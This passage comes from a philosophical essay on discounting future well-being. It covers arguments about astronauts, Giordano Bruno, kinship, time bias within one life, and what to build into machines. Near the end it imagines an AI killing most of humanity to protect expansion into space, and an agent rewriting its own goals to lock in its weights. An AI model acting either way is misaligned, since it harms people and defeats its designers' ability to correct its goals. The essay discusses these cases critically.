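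Cowen also imagines astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and come home thousands of years later, having hardly aged. If they return in a thousand years, someone who discounts at 1% a year gives their survival less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of a crew landing today, and might not give them enough fuel to land. The discounter could instead measure the delay by the astronauts' own clocks, but would then have to explain why the astronauts matter so much more than everyone else alive on Earth when they land.

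These examples count most strongly against discounting at steep rates or over long periods. At 0.6% a year, which is just enough to favour the three in the test question, a life fifty years away keeps 74% of its weight, and few people would find that monstrous. Over two thousand years, the same rate leaves a life with about six millionths of its weight. A discounter can avoid this by letting the rate fall with distance in time, as Lloyd does, but this makes the discounter's preferences time-inconsistent. So the examples make a constant positive rate hard to accept, but the case for a rate of zero also needs the premise that a date by itself is never a reason to care less.

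### Giordano Bruno and the time machine

Yudkowsky also applied discounting to the past. He reasoned that if lives count for less the further they are in the future, past lives should count for more than present ones. The philosopher Giordano Bruno was burned at the stake in 1600, 408 years before the essay. Someone with a 5% discount rate should therefore be willing to burn about 1.23 billion people alive to save him. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who would refuse doesn't have such a rate in their basic preferences.

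Yudkowsky was building on an argument by Carl Shulman, who told him that an AI with a 5% discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend all its resources on time travel. By his figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving one person in 1600 would be worth more than saving one person in 2008 for certain.

Both arguments assume that the discount function continues into the past. Someone can discount future goods exponentially without accepting this, because time consistency only concerns goods that are still to come. In the model of discounting Pettigrew uses, for example, past goods have full weight, so Bruno would count as one person. Readers of the essay pointed out that an agent with no built-in discounting might be just as keen on time travel, since money invested in 1600 would have had centuries to grow. It would also have an enormous incentive to look for a way to escape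 the universe before its heat death. Whatever its discount rate, an agent whose utility has no upper limit may chase remote chances of huge gains.

### What people's choices reveal

The economist Robin Hanson defended discount rates in a reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that we can help later people by investing money for them to spend as they like, but we seldom do so for anyone beyond our own families, which suggests that we care less about distant generations than about ourselves. A commenter made a similar point about the dead, many of whom wanted posterity to remember and honour them. We could do that now, but we rarely do.

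Another commenter defended the 5% rate itself. People will pay back $1.05 next year to have $1 today, and if they discount their own future at 5%, it seems odd to call a planner a bigot for doing the same for them.

An interest rate of 5% doesn't show that people discount well-being, though. By the Ramsey rule, they might demand that return even if δ were zero, because they expect to be richer. Small bequests to distant generations don't show it either. One LessWrong commenter observed that people invest in their children, who can manage the money better than a parent who is infirm or dead. Parents may care about all later generations but leave little to distant ones because they trust each generation to provide for the next.

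Market rates also leave out future people, who can't bid in today's markets. Cowen describes a thought experiment of John Broome's in which a trust fund borrows against future people's earnings and bids for policies on their behalf. The trustees would surely buy some protection for them. We can't use the experiment to find the correct discount rate, because we would already need a discount rate to work out how much the trust could borrow. But it shows that existing interest rates are not the result of a bargain between generations.

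Perplexed also said that most of mankind would reject a zero discount rate if asked. The surveys on saving lives partly support this, though the answers depend on the wording. Even a clear majority would show only what people now alive prefer. Borrowers who pay $1.05 for $1 are paying for their own impatience, but when someone saves three people today instead of four in fifty years, the consequences fall on people who had no say.

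### Discounting for kinship

The economist Nicholas Stern thought that the only ethical argument for a positive δ with any force came from our closer ties to nearer generations. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen (2019) develops this argument, which he calls discounting for kinship. Most people think that parents may, or should, care more about their own children than about strangers. Parents may also favour their grandchildren, though less strongly, and their concern may weaken further with each generation.

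The philosopher Simon Caney argues that discounting discriminates against later people, because a person's place in time is the wrong kind of thing to affect their moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status or that everyone should favour her. In the same way, someone could give later people less weight without thinking them less important.

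Date of birth is only a rough guide to kinship. Suppose a couple freeze an embryo, and another woman gives birth to their child fifty years later. Weighting by kinship gives the child the same weight as a sibling born next year, while a built-in discount rate of 1% a year gives the child only about 61% as much.

One of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to defend an ordinary discount rate is that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would judge differently if the one were the driver's own child. Mogensen also doubts how often the objection would apply. A large climate policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born. After a few centuries, there may be nobody who would have been better off under a different policy, because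 different people would have existed under it.

Parfit's other objection was that kinship can't justify a constant discount rate. Our descendants should never count for less than living strangers, so only the extra concern we have for relatives can fade. Mogensen illustrates the problem with a rate of 1.5%. If we gave descendants 500 years from now the weight implied by that rate, we would have to value one living relative as much as 1,710 living strangers. He accepts that the rate must fall with distance and that this makes a society's plans inconsistent over time. But he doesn't think a society needs to be consistent the way a person does, because later generations are different people with different children, and they can disagree with us without anyone being inconsistent.

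Suppose a woman gives strangers a weight of 1 and her children a weight of 9, and the extra 8 halves with each generation. Her grandchildren then have a weight of 5 and her great-grandchildren a weight of 3.

| Three people today | Four people in fifty years | Weights | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| strangers | strangers | 3 against 4 | four |
| her children | her great-grandchildren | 27 against 12 | three |
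| strangers | her great-grandchildren | 3 against 12 | four |

Kinship is a reason to favour people alive now only if they are closer relatives than the people who will live later. The rescue fund helps strangers, so kinship is no reason for it to discount. Mogensen makes the same point about rich countries deciding whether to help poor countries through development projects now or by limiting climate change. Most citizens of the rich countries are unrelated to the people who would benefit in either case.

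He thinks this limit largely disappears when humanity acts together. Suppose two children and an unrelated third person are drowning. Each child has one parent on the shore. The parents can save two people, but only if they cooperate. Neither has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the third person, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, everyone now alive may together have reason to favour the next generation, who are our children, over more distant descendants.

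The analogy is appealing, but Mogensen doesn't settle whether "the world community" consists of people or of states, or how a group with no procedure for making decisions could have reasons of its own. The argument also doesn't determine how much less weight future people should get. Humanity might favour its children and still give people in fifty years more than three quarters of the weight of people today, in which case it should save the four.

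### Discounting within one life

People who discount their own later pleasures aren't neglecting anyone else, so critics usually accuse them of irrationality. Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, examines the argument that rational preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another, and that a difference in timing is arbitrary.

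Podgorski tests the argument from arbitrariness on Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday. Most of us would think something has gone wrong with him. But followers of David Hume deny that basic preferences need reasons, and some other philosophers think a preference can be permissible without any reason for or against it. If a person's good consists in getting what they want, Garfield's dislike may even make Monday's pain worse for him. Podgorski lets readers decide whether to reject these views or tolerate Garfield. He thinks the argument is about as strong against ordinary impatience as against Garfield.

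The blog post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* gives a less painful example. A basketball fan might badly want the New York Knicks to win the championship in 2022 and care much less about a win in 2030. The preference about timing may be groundless, but so is the preference for the Knicks, and a theory that values satisfying people's preferences has to count both. The post argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to later generations, because the earlier and later benefits go to different people and no single person's preference covers both.

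Parfit thought a date alone was no reason to care less about an event, but he defended caring less about one's later self when few psychological connections to it remain. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that anyone who discounts this way will be open to exploitation, because memories and traits fade at different speeds and the discount rate therefore falls with delay. Suppose half of a person's connections to her present self fade at 10% a year and the other half at 0.5%. In the first year she loses 5% of them, but in the fifty-first she loses only 0.6% of those that remain, because nearly all the fast-fading ones have gone.

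An unknown hazard produced the same kind of discount curve, but a fund that discounted for that reason could keep to its plans because it updated its estimate of the hazard as it survived. A person, however, keeps forming new short-lived memories, so if her days are much alike, her discount curve restarts every morning. She satisfies time invariance but violates stationarity, which makes her time inconsistent.

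Ahmed uses a deliberately extreme example to show how this could leave someone worse off. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, a unit on Thursday is worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday to her, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday, Wednesday is close, and a unit on Thursday is worth only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday to her, so she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day, although she could have had 60 on each by refusing both trades.

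Foreseeing the offers wouldn't save her. She would expect to accept Tuesday's trade whatever she did on Monday, so Monday's trade would still look worth making. She would need a way to commit on Monday to refusing Tuesday's offer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, replying to a similar warning about preferences that reverse, suggested such commitments. He compared a person's earlier and later selves to separate people with different goals, who can also bargain to avoid a fight.

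Pettigrew defends Parfit. He argues that people's days differ, since someone may remember the first day of a new job far longer than an ordinary one, and that it seems reasonable for their concern for the next day to vary accordingly. He accepts that many people who discount in Parfit's way could still lose out as Alice does, but denies that this makes them irrational. Like Callender, he points out that they have no particular reason to expect the offers that would exploit them. We could avoid the danger by always giving all our selves equal weight, but Pettigrew thinks we would then feel alienated from our decisions, because we would have to serve distant selves who share few of our beliefs or values.

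Podgorski thinks that this supports favouring our present projects, which is different from caring less about later pleasure and pain. Someone may resent making sacrifices now for a future self's passion for underwater hockey, but they presumably still want that self to be free of pain. He imagines a man called Jekyll who needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it afterwards. If his connection to the drugged Jekyll is less than half as strong as his connection to himself before the pill, Parfit's view favours the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should obviously choose the shorter one, and this seems right.

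Even if Parfit is right, his argument doesn't apply to the test question, because the people saved in fifty years don't need to share any memories with the person who saves them.

### Would a discounter neglect catastrophe?

In the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, Goetz warned that an agent who discounts exponentially would have almost no interest in preventing the eventual extinction of all life. He imagined a civilisation spreading across the galaxy at the speed of light, with utility at any moment proportional to the number of stars it had reached, which grows roughly with the square of time. He assumed that invested money doubles every ten years and inferred that the weight of a good halves every ten years, a discount rate of about 6.9% a year.

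In Goetz's integral, the first ten years contribute only 3.3% of the total, because the civilisation reaches so few stars in that time. He mistakenly gave this figure as the contribution of everything after the first ten years. Correcting the error delays the cut-off but doesn't remove it, since about 97% of the total value arrives in the first century and all but 0.01% in the first two. This agent would accept the certain extinction of humanity in two hundred years in return for a gain today of slightly more than 0.01% of the total.

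Goetz concluded that we might not want to hand the universe over to a rational maximiser of expected utility. One reader objected that he had confused rational agents with agents that discount exponentially. Goetz answered that exponential discounting is the standard assumption and the only consistent kind. But discounting at zero or 0.0001% is exponential too, and he took his rate from returns on money, which may be high because people expect to be richer. His calculation is a good reason not to write such a rate into a utility function, but it isn't evidence that a maximiser must have one.

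He also worried that the distant future, if given full weight, might overwhelm every concern about the present. An AI that cared enough about the next billion years might kill 90% of the people on Earth if they threatened humanity's expansion into space. The worry is serious, but a discount rate is a clumsy remedy. A better one is to attach a large negative utility to the act of killing, which would protect people now without making the agent indifferent to later extinction.

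### What to build into a machine

Tyler argued against building a discount rate into a machine because the rate would remain after its causes had gone. He mocked the idea of copying human short-sightedness by imagining an ethics graduate who complains that the computer at Britain's Met Office forecasts the weather three months ahead when ordinary people don't look that far. He said that we use machines to go beyond our limits, and that governments that can't see past the next election already do enough harm.

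Perplexed denied wanting to wire in any discount rate, and especially opposed wiring in zero. Evolution may have given people their discounting for instrumental reasons, but he thought it could still be one of their basic values. A machine whose task was to discover and adopt human values would then adopt human discounting too, and could revise it as people lived longer or new generations replaced old ones. He thought the real disagreement was that he wanted to preserve human values while Tyler distrusted them.

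Tyler's argument is a good reason not to build derived discounting into the utility function, since a capable machine can calculate it for itself. The argument doesn't show that people should value all dates equally. If the designers care less about later lives, a machine that acts on their preferences, as Tyler wanted, will have a discount rate in its utility function.

Perplexed's proposal requires the machine to separate people's values from their doubts. Suppose people discount at 2% a year only because of risk. If the machine copies the 2% as a value and then allows for the same risk in its own calculations, it will discount at 4%. Four lives fifty years away would then count as much as 0.54 present lives instead of 1.47.

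A discount rate that changes with delay creates a further problem if a machine can rewrite its own goals. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an agent that gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to benefits over the following ninety-nine years, and no weight to anything later. If someone switched it on in 2026, it would expect its later selves to favour different years. To prevent this, it would tie its weights permanently to calendar dates, and so would give no weight to anything after 2126. A machine with a constant discount rate, including a rate of zero, would have no such reason to change itself.
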